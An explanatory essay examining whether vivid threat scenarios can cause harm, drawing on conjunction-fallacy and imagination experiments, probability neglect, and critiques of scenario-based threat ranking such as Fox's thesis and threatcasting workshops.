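# Can persuasive threat scenarios make a situation worse?

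## What is a threat scenario, and how could it do harm?

A threat scenario is a story of how a specific danger could come about and what would follow. Governments, armed forces and companies write these stories to prepare for events such as a pandemic from an unknown virus or a sudden shortage of oil. Most include no estimate of how likely the danger is. They circulate as planning papers, training exercises, essays and sometimes fiction, and their writers usually want readers to act on them. Sociologists, security writers and planners have asked whether a convincing threat scenario can leave people worse off than if nobody had told it.

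### Scenarios, forecasts and base rates

In its official glossary of risk terms, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) defines a scenario as a hypothetical situation made up of a hazard, something it affects, and the surrounding conditions, including consequences where appropriate. Once the situation occurs, the department calls it an incident.

A forecast is a claim about how likely a defined event is by a defined date. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government gives both a scenario and a forecast for a pandemic. In the scenario, "disease X", an illness caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified, affects half the population and strains health and social care for several years. The forecast is a 5–25% likelihood over the next five years, the period the government uses for risks without a malicious cause. A reader could find the scenario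 plausible and still think the percentage is too high. The scenario is a "reasonable worst case", meaning the worst plausible version of a risk after planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. The government cautions in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) that such scenarios are not predictions.

A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Meteorologists can average the number of severe Atlantic hurricanes over many seasons. For new or very rare events, such as a catastrophic terrorist attack, DHS accepts that past frequencies generally cannot give a precise estimate, and analysts rely on expert judgement instead.

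Threat assessment means identifying and evaluating people, actions or events that could do harm. For a deliberate attack, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) treats "threat" as the probability that someone attempts it and "vulnerability" as the probability that the attempt succeeds. Analysts combine both with the likely consequences to estimate risk. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found many of the department's models weak, partly because their complexity made them hard to validate. Official probability estimates therefore deserve as much scrutiny as narrative scenarios.

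### Why planners use stories

Planners use stories mainly when they have no record of similar past events. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, give the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron as examples of events with no suitable class of earlier cases. Without such a class, nobody can check whether a probability estimate is any good, and planners may treat the event as impossible.

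Pierre Wack, who ran the business environment division of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell's planning group in the 1970s, had another objection to forecasts. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) wrote that forecasts are often reasonably accurate because forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, but that this assumption makes forecasts fail just when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters was for US output to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

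Shell's planners turned to scenarios instead, and according to Wack, the company's managers were ready for the possibility of the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. Wack was describing his own department's success, so his account of the method is more useful than that claim. His team looked at events that had already happened and worked out which consequences were still to come, just as someone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can expect trouble downstream within days.

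Wright and Goodwin describe a version of the method in which a team lists what it regards as fixed and what it regards as uncertain, then groups the items by cause and effect. The team picks the two groups that combine the most impact with the most uncertainty, chooses two outcomes for each, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. Managers then look for plans that hold up in several of the stories. Having several different stories may keep people from growing too confident in any one of them. Readers of a memo or newspaper essay that tells only one story don't have that protection.

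Refusing to imagine a danger can also do harm. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* opens with Brigadier General Billy Mitchell, who proposed early in the twentieth century that aircraft could sink battleships with bombs. The US Secretary of War, Newton Baker, thought the idea so absurd that he offered to stand on the bridge of a battleship while Mitchell tried to bomb it.

### Why a detailed story is improbable

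Every uncertain step that a writer adds to a story lowers the probability of the whole. Suppose that a scenario has eight steps, and that each step is 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability that all eight happen is 0.8 multiplied by itself eight times:

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168, or about 17%.

The figure drops to 51% after three steps and 41% after four. For the eight-step story to be more likely than not, each step would have to be about 92% likely.

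The words "given that all the earlier ones have happened" are essential. A national power cut makes a water supply failure more likely, so the right probability to use for the water failure is the one that applies once the power is off. Multiplying the stand-alone probabilities of events that make one another more likely will make the story look less likely than it is.

Wright and Goodwin call the likelihood of any one detailed scenario "infinitesimal". They also report that people who imagine a chain of causes and effects tend to judge it more likely than they would by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. This resembles the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a broader event that includes it.

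None of this shows that the underlying danger is small, because other routes may lead to the same disaster. DHS works through an invented example. There is a 5% chance that someone attacks a system, a 10% chance that staff then fail to stop the attack, and a 30% chance that the security equipment fails too. The attack story as a whole has a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015, or 0.15%. But a natural disaster, with a probability of 20%, would damage the same system. The chance of damage by either route is

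1 − (0.8 × 0.9985) = 0.2012, or about 20%.

A critic who proved that the attack story had only a 1-in-670 chance of happening would still know almost nothing about the danger to the system. An official who spent the whole budget on guards would make the opposite mistake by preparing only for the attack. Wright and Goodwin warn that people who build a scenario may make this second mistake in practice, discounting serious events outside its causal chain.

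A 17% chance of disaster is not small either. It would fall in the second-highest band of likelihood on the UK government's five-point scale.

### Four routes from a story to harm

A threat scenario can do harm only through what people do or feel after they hear it. Several steps lead from hearing the scenario to the harm, and if any one of them doesn't happen, the scenario can't do harm by that route.

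The plainest way a threat scenario can do harm is by misdirecting money. For this to happen, the scenario must convince someone who controls a budget that a particular danger is pressing, and money must move as a result into measures that work mainly against that danger. The money must also have had a better use, and the loss of what it would have achieved there is the opportunity cost. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls an attack scenario that is too specific a "movie-plot threat" (*Beyond Security Theater*, 2009). After the London bombings of 2005, he argued in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005) that billions spent on defending subways would be wasted if the next attackers bombed a bus. He preferred spending on emergency response, which, as Schneier (2007) pointed out, helps whatever the terrorists plan and also helps after a natural disaster.

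The argument is good but a little incomplete. Spending on defense should be judged against the alternatives, using the evidence available at the time. Fire insurance isn't wasted just because the house didn't burn, and defending a subway may have been a reasonable bet even if the bomb went off elsewhere. Attackers who switch to an unprotected target may also lose time, use up resources, expose themselves to surveillance or settle for a less damaging attack, according to DHS. In some cases, though, the switch leads them to an attack that is more likely to succeed or does more damage.

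A scenario can also create new dangers, either through its audience or through the preparations it inspires. The audience poses a danger only if a hostile reader learns something useful that he would not soon have found out otherwise, and has the means and the will to use it. The risk of harm from spreading true information is called an information hazard. Preparations can be dangerous even without a hostile reader. If officials believe the scenario and respond to it, their response may go wrong, or a rival may take it for a threat and respond in turn. DHS uses the term "self-imposed risks" for risks that people create through the unintended results of their own protective strategies.

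A threat scenario can do harm through public fear only if many people hear it, come to see the danger as closer or more likely, and either suffer from the worry or change their behaviour in a way that does more harm than good. The DHS glossary gives the example of people using public transport less after a threat against a subway. This could be harmful, depending on how real the threat was and how people travelled instead. Schneier writes in *Movie-Plot Threats* that detail matters because people easily picture specific plots and frighten themselves with them.

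Boing Boing (2009) quoted a column in which Schneier objected to asking science fiction writers for terrorism scenarios, arguing that more imagination adds to fear and to overestimates of risk. Much of the disagreement depends on what went wrong before September 2001. If officials failed because they lacked imagination, more of it might be worth some extra fear. Schneier denies that this was why they failed, and blames failures of coordination and control within the FBI and the attackers' luck.

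With premature action, the danger may be real and the remedy right, but the timing is wrong. Action is premature only if a decision maker hears the story, concludes that there is no time to wait, and takes a step with serious drawbacks when waiting or a less drastic step had a better expected result on the evidence at the time. Often he cannot easily reverse what he did. A step that turns out to be unnecessary is not premature for that reason alone. The introduction to Wack's article gives a possible example. After war broke out between Iran and Iraq, other oil companies stockpiled reserves and lost money when a glut arrived and prices collapsed. Shell, the company with the scenario planners, had sold its excess before then and avoided the loss. To call the stockpiling premature, we would need to know what the other companies could reasonably have expected when they bought.

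### What "worse" means

A scenario makes a situation worse if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. A decline after the scenario appeared is not enough to show this, since things may have been getting worse anyway. The comparison also has to cover everything the scenario changed, so a warning that wastes some money but saves many lives has left people better off. It also has to allow for the possibility that, without the scenario, the danger could have arrived when nobody was prepared.

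Nobody can observe that other world, and the difficulty is greatest when real events push in the same direction as the scenario at the same time. Suppose that a gloomy story about an industry appears in the same week as poor results from its largest firms, and share prices fall. Either could explain the fall. (The Citrini memo, a fictional memo about AI that some blamed for a fall in share prices in February 2026, raises this kind of problem.) The poor results may even have prompted the story, as Wright and Goodwin note that scenarios tend to include whatever is worrying the media at the time. The story may also have only deepened a fall that was coming anyway, or brought it forward by a few days.

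In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) explains that a belief caused an outcome only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If the belief only reflected the facts, changing it would have made no difference. Experimenters can test this by telling teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, have unusual promise, and comparing those pupils with the rest at the end of the year. Nobody can assign threat scenarios to governments at random, so researchers rely on weaker methods. Economic historians, for example, try to predict bank failures from the banks' finances and outside economic shocks, and treat panic as a plausible cause of the failures they cannot predict. But those failures could also be due to anything the historians did not measure.

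The best available evidence about a threat scenario's effect is likely to be weaker: records in which officials cite the story as their reason for acting, action that began after the story but before the bad news, or a comparison with similar places where few people heard the story.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps to bring about what it predicts. A common example is a bank run. If a rumour spreads that depositors are about to withdraw more than a bank can cope with, the rumour can come true and the bank may collapse (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2022). The sociologist Robert K. Merton, who introduced the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), described an invented bank that was sound until its customers believed otherwise. The first withdrawals alarm other depositors, whose withdrawals alarm still more,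 until the bank cannot pay. Merton saw the same pattern between two nations that believe war is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, arms pile up, and the expectation of war helps to produce it.

Biggs adds a condition to Merton's definition. At least some of the people involved must believe they merely noticed a fact that they helped to create. Depositors in a bank run, for example, think they got out of a bank that was already failing.

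A self-defeating prophecy leads people to prevent what it predicts. In Wright and Goodwin's example, a forecast that one party will win an election may change how people vote, so that the party loses. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" and compared people's behaviour with what it would have been without the prediction. Judging whether a threat scenario has made things worse requires the same comparison.

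Most people who publish a threat scenario hope that it will defeat itself in this way. If it does, the disaster doesn't happen and the warning looks mistaken. Wright and Goodwin observe that no decision maker gets credit for a disaster that did not occur. A self-fulfilling prophecy, however, makes its author look right. The man who started the rumour about Merton's bank could cite its closure as proof that he had been right.

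## Does a vivid scenario make an event seem more likely?

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of their 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

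The second story has an extra step, so it cannot be more probable than the first. Yet *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reported that the extra step more than tripled the average estimate, from 0.14% for the break alone to 0.47% for the invasion and the break. (These averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high guesses from dominating.)

The same thing happened with 245 students at the University of British Columbia. Half estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and gave an average of 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood with that many deaths, and gave an average of 3.1%. The forecasters in Istanbul also gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, but gave the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil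 prices a 0.36% chance. Tversky and Kahneman suspected this last gap was fairly small because anyone who imagines such a drop thinks of a price rise anyway.

Each participant in these experiments saw only one version of each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The error appears only when we compare the groups. People who read a threat scenario are in the same position, because they rarely see the event stated on its own alongside the story.

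### What the added detail does

Not every added detail has this effect. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random from the men of British Columbia. They asked whether it was more probable that Mr F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the longer description. When another 90 students got a version in which the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%. The rates seem to differ because a man's age helps explain his own heart attack but not someone else's.

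Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. When one of the findings was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. That share rose to 50% when the finding added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police", even though this excluded killings for any other reason.

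Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause had already occurred than how likely both are to occur. Suppose you think an invasion has a 1% chance of happening, and that a break in relations would have a 40% chance of following it. The probability of both is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, or 0.4%. But the 40% comes to mind first and raises your estimate of that probability.

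This also makes some dangers easier to overlook. A plan succeeding through a series of likely steps makes a better story than a plan failing in one of many separate, individually unlikely ways, even when failure is just as likely overall. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability by building scenarios will tend to favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps.

### "Probable" can mean "plausible"

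The best-known conjunction problem concerns Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared about discrimination as a student. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that many of these people haven't made a mistake about probability because they were answering another question. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean "plausible" or "credible". Readers will assume that Linda's description is relevant to the answer, and it is much more relevant to whether a claim is plausible than to how often it would be true.

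To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person with weak German. Fifteen of the 18 ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. Only seven of the students' 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". In another version of the problem, they asked 20 other students how many of 200 women were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and feminists, and none of these students gave a higher number for the second group.

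In a further study with 90 students in Salzburg, some rated how typical Linda was of bank tellers before they judged probability. Because they had already used her description for that rating, they had less reason to read the probability question as another question about typicality. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud.

These results are good evidence about Linda but weaker evidence about Istanbul, where the forecasters chose among percentages on a scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. A professional forecaster who ticks a percentage probably doesn't mean "this makes a good story", although we can't rule it out. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a test that didn't use the word "probability". Students could bet that rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones would produce the sequence red-green-red-red-red, or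 the same sequence with a green in front. The longer sequence can never come up without the shorter one, but it has a higher share of green and so looks more typical of the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one.

How often people make this error depends heavily on the wording, as Tversky and Kahneman themselves found. In one version of the heart attack problem, where students gave percentages, 65% made the error. Only 25% made it when they had to say how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, and 11% when they first had to say how many of the men were over 55. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think that the word "frequency" leaves less room for other meanings. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of another.

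When people discuss a threat scenario, misunderstanding a word can be nearly as harmful as misjudging the odds. An expert may call an attack "quite probable", meaning that nothing in the story is absurd. A minister may take this as a claim about odds and fund a defence that neither would have supported if they had used numbers.

### When the story supplies a missing cause

There is a more troublesome objection. A forecaster who gave the break in relations a 0.14% chance may have forgotten about Poland, so that the story reminded others of something relevant. The total probability of a break includes every way in which it could come about:

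P(break) = P(invasion) × P(break if invasion) + P(no invasion) × P(break if no invasion).

Suppose that an invasion has a 2% chance, that a break would follow an invasion with a 20% chance, and that the chance of a break is otherwise 0.1%. Then

P(break) = 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%.

A forecaster who never thought of Poland would put the chance of a break at 0.1%, which is far too low. One who read the scenario and put the chance of both the invasion and the break at 0.4% would be exactly right. So the Istanbul experiment shows that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which group was wrong, and it may have been the one that didn't read the scenario.

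Planners write scenarios partly to identify such causes. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. They also found that mentioning a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to people immediately. People learn something from a scenario when it includes a motive they would not have thought of immediately, so a rise in their estimates is not always a bias.

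One way to separate learning from bias is to ask people about all the possible outcomes at once. Someone who discovers a new way one outcome could happen should lower the probability of the others, so that the total stays at 100%. In exercises of this kind, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists about the possible futures of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might or might not secede, and had them work through increasingly specific scenarios. The probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

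Being reminded of a forgotten cause can't explain this. A specialist who thinks of a new way for Quebec to leave should become less sure that Canada will stay together. Tetlock's specialists instead seem to have found each story convincing while they were thinking about it, without lowering their estimates for other outcomes. The problem was worse among the specialists he called foxes, who drew on many different ideas, than among the hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea. Foxes were the better forecasters in his wider research, but their readiness to take many possibilities seriously appears to have made them easier to persuade with a series of stories.

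### What scenarios do to planners

Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on business strategy, thought planners could use the bias in Tetlock's result, since several believable stories might make overconfident managers less sure of their forecasts. *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments testing this idea with confidence ranges, the intervals within which people expect a figure such as next year's market share to fall. His business students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. In 1996, however, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found the opposite among psychology undergraduates, who became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of matters such as world population. Their study had a control group, which Schoemaker's lacked, but their students knew less than his about what they were forecasting.

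Both experiments relied on students. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three one-day workshops at American transport agencies with practitioners such as company owners, transport executives and government planners. The agencies wanted advice on investments in highways, ports and railways for the next 30 years. Each participant first gave an opinion on the investments, then studied one scenario in detail with a small group, then saw how the other groups had judged the same investments in other scenarios.

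Using several scenarios made the experts neither more nor less confident overall. At an ocean port where the researchers used a fine-grained scale, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 afterwards, although 198 of the 285 individual judgements changed.

The effect of a single scenario was easier to see. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in favour of it, compared with 47% among all changed judgements. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69% of the changes went against it. Part of this may be the experts' wish to be consistent, since they had just voted on each investment in front of their colleagues, and those votes decided which investments counted as useful. But the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so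 the experts had not chosen scenarios that suited their existing views.

After one scenario, experts at a state transport department changed only 36% of the judgements they had been most confident about at the start, compared with about 70% of the others. A threat scenario may therefore have the most influence on officials who have not yet made up their minds.

At the third workshop, the researchers asked 27 experts how firmly the agency should commit itself. Before the workshop, 65% of the answers favoured the least flexible option, building specific projects. After the experts had seen several scenarios, that share fell to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. If this holds elsewhere, seeing several scenarios could make premature action less likely.

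None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some answers would have changed without the workshops, and we don't know how many. The researchers also never asked how likely each scenario was, so their work concerns the choice of investments and doesn't test the conjunction fallacy itself.

### Imagining an event

Picturing an outcome can be enough to make it seem more likely, so a writer may not need to supply a detailed chain of causes. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports that students who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Some of the students also had to explain the imagined result, but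 this made no further difference.

Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. His second experiment had more mixed results. He asked 93 students to imagine either a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Imagination may have less effect on a figure that people can work out in other ways.

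In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter tested whether imagining a scenario affected what people did later. They gave some homeowners information about cable television, then a fairly new product, and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. When the company offered them a subscription two to six weeks later, 47% of those who had imagined it subscribed, compared with 20% of those who had only received information. But cable television is pleasant, and imagining it may have made the homeowners want it more without making any event seem more likely. In another experiment by Gregory and colleagues, people who had imagined being in a car accident later agreed more strongly with statements about traffic safety, in what they thought was an unrelated telephone survey. That is closer to a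 threat scenario, though agreeing with the statements did not require them to do anything.

Trying to imagine an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In an experiment first published in 1985, students tried to imagine catching a disease (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*). When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, the students thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, they thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had not tried to imagine it. They apparently took the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that they were unlikely to get it.

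A clumsy or abstract threat scenario could therefore do harm by reassuring people. This matters most for dangers nobody has experienced, which are often the hardest to imagine but may still be serious.

Repetition may add to the effect when the event is emotional. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine 90 pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounters with people they knew. On the final day the students imagined half of the encounters four times and the rest once, then rated how plausible each was on a scale from 1 to 5. Repetition raised the average rating from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant encounters and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones, but hardly changed it for neutral ones.

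The unpleasant encounters seemed the least plausible at first, but after four repetitions they seemed about as plausible as the neutral ones. The students expected only 18% of their experiences over the next five years to be negative, so the repetition had probably made unpleasant events seem more ordinary than the students themselves believed they were. But the study measured plausibility, and a person can find an argument with a friend plausible without expecting it. Findings about awkward meetings also may not apply to events like pandemics.

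### Why the same story affects people differently

People have no memories of a new danger, so they have to draw on other experiences to judge how likely it is. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) propose in *Imagining the Future* that people recall experiences that resemble the danger and use them to simulate it. The closer the resemblance, the easier the danger is to simulate and the more likely it seems. But memories also compete, so an experience that doesn't resemble the danger can keep people from recalling one that does and make the danger seem less likely.

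Their evidence comes partly from surveys of 4,525 Americans in 2020. Respondents estimated how many of 1,000 people infected with COVID-19 would die. The median answer was 3.3% and the mean was 8.6%, while scientists at the time put the figure at about 0.68%. People who had been in hospital during the previous year for something other than COVID-19 gave a mean of 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. Those who overestimated how many Americans have red hair were also more pessimistic about the disease, which suggests that fear alone cannot explain their high estimates, because red hair is not a threat.

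Respondents aged 18 to 30 estimated their own risk of dying, if infected, at 8% on average, when the actual risk was about 0.01%. The oldest respondents estimated theirs at 3.6%, when it was about 4.7%. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that older people's memories of the many other troubles they had survived made it harder for them to imagine dying of a new disease.

A survey can't establish this, because people who have been in hospital differ from others in many ways. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment in which they prompted some people to recall particular experiences before estimating the risk of a severe cyberattack. Prompting raised estimates more when the experience seemed similar to a cyberattack, even if it had nothing to do with computers. Prompting also weakened the influence of people's other memories.

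If they are right, two officials can both understand a scenario correctly and still judge its probability very differently. Comparing a new danger to a familiar disaster may raise one reader's estimate and barely affect another's. The comparison could also keep a reader from recalling something that would have been a better guide.

### Paying to avoid a vivid danger

A frightening scenario may also make people care less about how likely the event is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome would be but barely respond to its probability.

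In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a risk. The median student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. In another group, the median student would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. The shock was 99 times as likely in the second case, but students would pay only about 1.4 times as much to avoid it.

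If officials behaved like this, correcting the probability in a threat scenario would hardly affect their spending, but the evidence for this is thin. The sums were hypothetical, and students who had never priced an electric shock may just have named a modest amount. Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper also included an experiment in which 40 students chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. Most chose the money when either prize was certain, but the kiss when the chance of winning was only 1%. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment with thousands of people in *Many Labs 2* (2018) and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. They did not repeat the electric shock experiment, so their work neither supports nor undermines that result.

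In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. One group offered an average of about $14 for a policy covering death from terrorism, while another group offered about $12 for a policy covering death for any reason. The second policy also covered terrorism, so it was worth at least as much as the first.

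This looks like the conjunction fallacy showing up in what people will pay. The word "terrorism" may have made an attack seem more likely than death from all causes, or it may have made people willing to pay more regardless of the odds. We can't tell which from Johnson's figures. The difference matters in practice because a better estimate should help people who have misjudged the odds, but it won't do much for people who are ignoring them.

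### How large and how lasting is the effect?

In their scenario experiments, Tversky and Kahneman found that probability estimates for the longer story were between 1.4 and 3.4 times as high as those for the plain event. We shouldn't take this as the usual effect of a threat scenario, because they designed their problems to produce errors and said that the results are not an unbiased guide to how common such errors are.

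The absolute changes were small, at most about one percentage point, but for a very costly disaster they can still be enough to change a budget. If a measure would entirely prevent a $10 billion disaster, the most it is worth spending on that measure is the expected loss, which is $14 million at a probability of 0.14% and $47 million at 0.47%. An official who had read the scenario could therefore defend spending $33 million more under the same sensible rule.

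Much less is known about how long the effect lasts. Szpunar and Schacter's students gave their ratings ten minutes after the repeated imagining. Phadnis and colleagues collected the last answers at the end of the workshop and listed the effect's duration as a question for future research. The cable television study has the longest gap, up to six weeks, but it tracked purchases, and homeowners may subscribe without remembering why the idea appeals to them.

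People in laboratory studies also usually hear a story only once, whereas an official may hear about the same threat for months from colleagues, newspapers and training exercises. In a study by Craig Anderson (1983), the more often people imagined doing something, such as donating blood, the more convinced they became that they would do it. But they were predicting their own behaviour, which they could control.

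## Can threat scenarios send public money to the wrong place?

Officials who want money to prepare for a danger that has not yet appeared usually need a story to support the request. In *Putting the Lid on the Devil's Toy Box*, Andrew Fox (2018), an analyst at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, proposed that science fiction writers turn the most alarming uses of new technologies into vivid, emotionally compelling stories. Agency heads could then use these as "sales tools" when asking members of Congress for research funds.

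The stories were part of a proposal that Fox wrote as a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Its main purpose was to rank future threats so that a research agency could decide which to work on first. A team of about 30 people looks for technologies that could reach the market within five to ten years and that terrorists or criminals could misuse. The team thinks up about 180 short scenarios, criticises them and keeps the twelve that pose the worst threats. Small groups, each led by a science fiction writer, develop these twelve, and the writers turn each one into a narrative of 15 to 20 pages. Finally, the team estimates the damage and probability for each story and multiplies them to get its risk. The exercise takes about six months.

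### Ranking threats by their worst outcomes

Fox took some trouble over probability. Technical experts estimate the chance that each technology will reach the market by looking at its components one at a time. Everyone on the team also takes a forecasting test, and on each later question the organisers ignore almost half the team, choosing whom to keep by this score:

score = confidence − 2.5 × average error on the test.

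Participants rate their own confidence on a scale up to 5. The error runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones, and someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would get 0.5. A careful forecaster with an error of 0.2 who rated her confidence at 3 would score 3 − (2.5 × 0.2) = 2.5. Her colleague has an error of 0.9, which is much worse than answering 50% every time. If he rated his confidence at 5, he would score 5 − (2.5 × 0.9) = 2.75, and the organisers would drop her first.

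The order of the steps is another weakness, because participants read the finished narratives before they estimate the damage and the chance that someone will misuse the technology. If vivid detail makes events seem more likely, as several experiments in the last section suggest, a threat could rank higher because its narrative was better written.

The damage figures are deliberately extreme. Fox asks participants to ignore 95% of the possible outcomes and estimate only the most severe 5%, leaving out attacks that misfire or partly succeed. This can put threats in the wrong order. Suppose that two attacks are equally likely. The first would usually cost $1 billion, but in the worst 5% of cases it would cost $100 billion. The second would always cost $20 billion. Fox's method ranks the first attack higher, at $100 billion against $20 billion. But its average cost is

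0.95 × $1 billion + 0.05 × $100 billion = $5.95 billion,

which is less than a third of the cost of the second.

Fox acknowledged that the ranking is no basis for a budget request, because it only helps to divide a research budget that already exists. Before anyone used it to justify a budget, he wanted two checks. Cost estimators would give each kind of damage a range of values and run simulations to find a realistic range for the total. Researchers would use records of successful and failed terrorist attacks to test the team's assumptions about what makes an attack more or less likely.

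But the narratives could reach Congress without the checks. A legislator who reads a gripping 15-page story, or its one-page summary, may not know that the damage in it comes from the worst 5% of outcomes. Fox's warning applies to the ranking, but he expected the stories to help raise money.

He also gave an argument for raising it. A homeowner with a leak over his bed will call a roofer before he thinks about fire insurance, even though a fire could cost him everything. Fox thought that homeland security agencies likewise spend their money on familiar problems and neglect remote but much larger ones. To estimate what the "insurance" might be worth, he counted two attacks in 50 years that roughly resembled the ones he feared, those of 11 September 2001 and the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. That is a rate of 4% a year, so at $1 trillion per attack the expected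 loss is $40 billion a year, or $67 billion if the count covers only the last 30 years. The research budget of the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate averaged $445 million a year from 2010 to 2014.

These sums depend heavily on doubtful assumptions. Fox says his procedure would have discarded the actual Tokyo attack because it did too little damage. Without that attack, the 50-year figure falls by half, to $20 billion. The attacks of 2001 used box cutters and airliners, so neither case shows how often new technologies cause catastrophes. Much of the cost that Fox attributes to the 2001 attacks also came from the American response, including the war in Afghanistan and part of the war in Iraq. An expected loss of $40 billion would justify spending $40 billion only on something that prevented the whole loss, and no research programme can be guaranteed to do that.

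Fox's last defence was that research is worthwhile even if the threat never appears. Of 113 projects at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, 34 had no direct military use but led to civilian technology. This is a good reason to fund research, but not a reason to choose one threat over another. A project on a more probable danger might have produced as many useful by-products.

### Stories without probabilities

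Threatcasting is a related method in which groups imagine a threat ten years ahead and work backwards to find how to prevent it. In *Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2018), two of its developers describe a workshop in Arizona with 47 participants from government, the armed forces, business and universities. After hearing from experts, small groups rolled a 20-sided die to choose which of the experts' points their story would use, so that nobody could pick only those that suited their own view of the future. They then invented a person, a place and a threat. One group imagined a billionaire whose artificial intelligence for managing electricity ended up directing a robot army in the Middle East.

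Each group also listed "gates", which are actions that defenders could take, and "flags", which are observable events outside their control that would indicate the threat was approaching. An agency could use flags to delay expensive measures until it had more evidence. Fox's ranking includes no such flags. But threatcasting doesn't ask participants to estimate how likely their story is, so a budget office can't use it to compare the threat with others.

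Johnson and Vanatta, who developed the method, write in *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?* that managers are reluctant to pay for something that may never happen, and that vivid detail makes such investments "feel much more pressing". They describe an event that the technology company Cisco organised for large firms, including Citi and Intel. The firms received a story in which terrorists hack smart refrigerators to make them order far too much food, then smuggle a radioactive bomb into New York while the ports are clogged. By the end, the firms had funded four of the event's five ideas.

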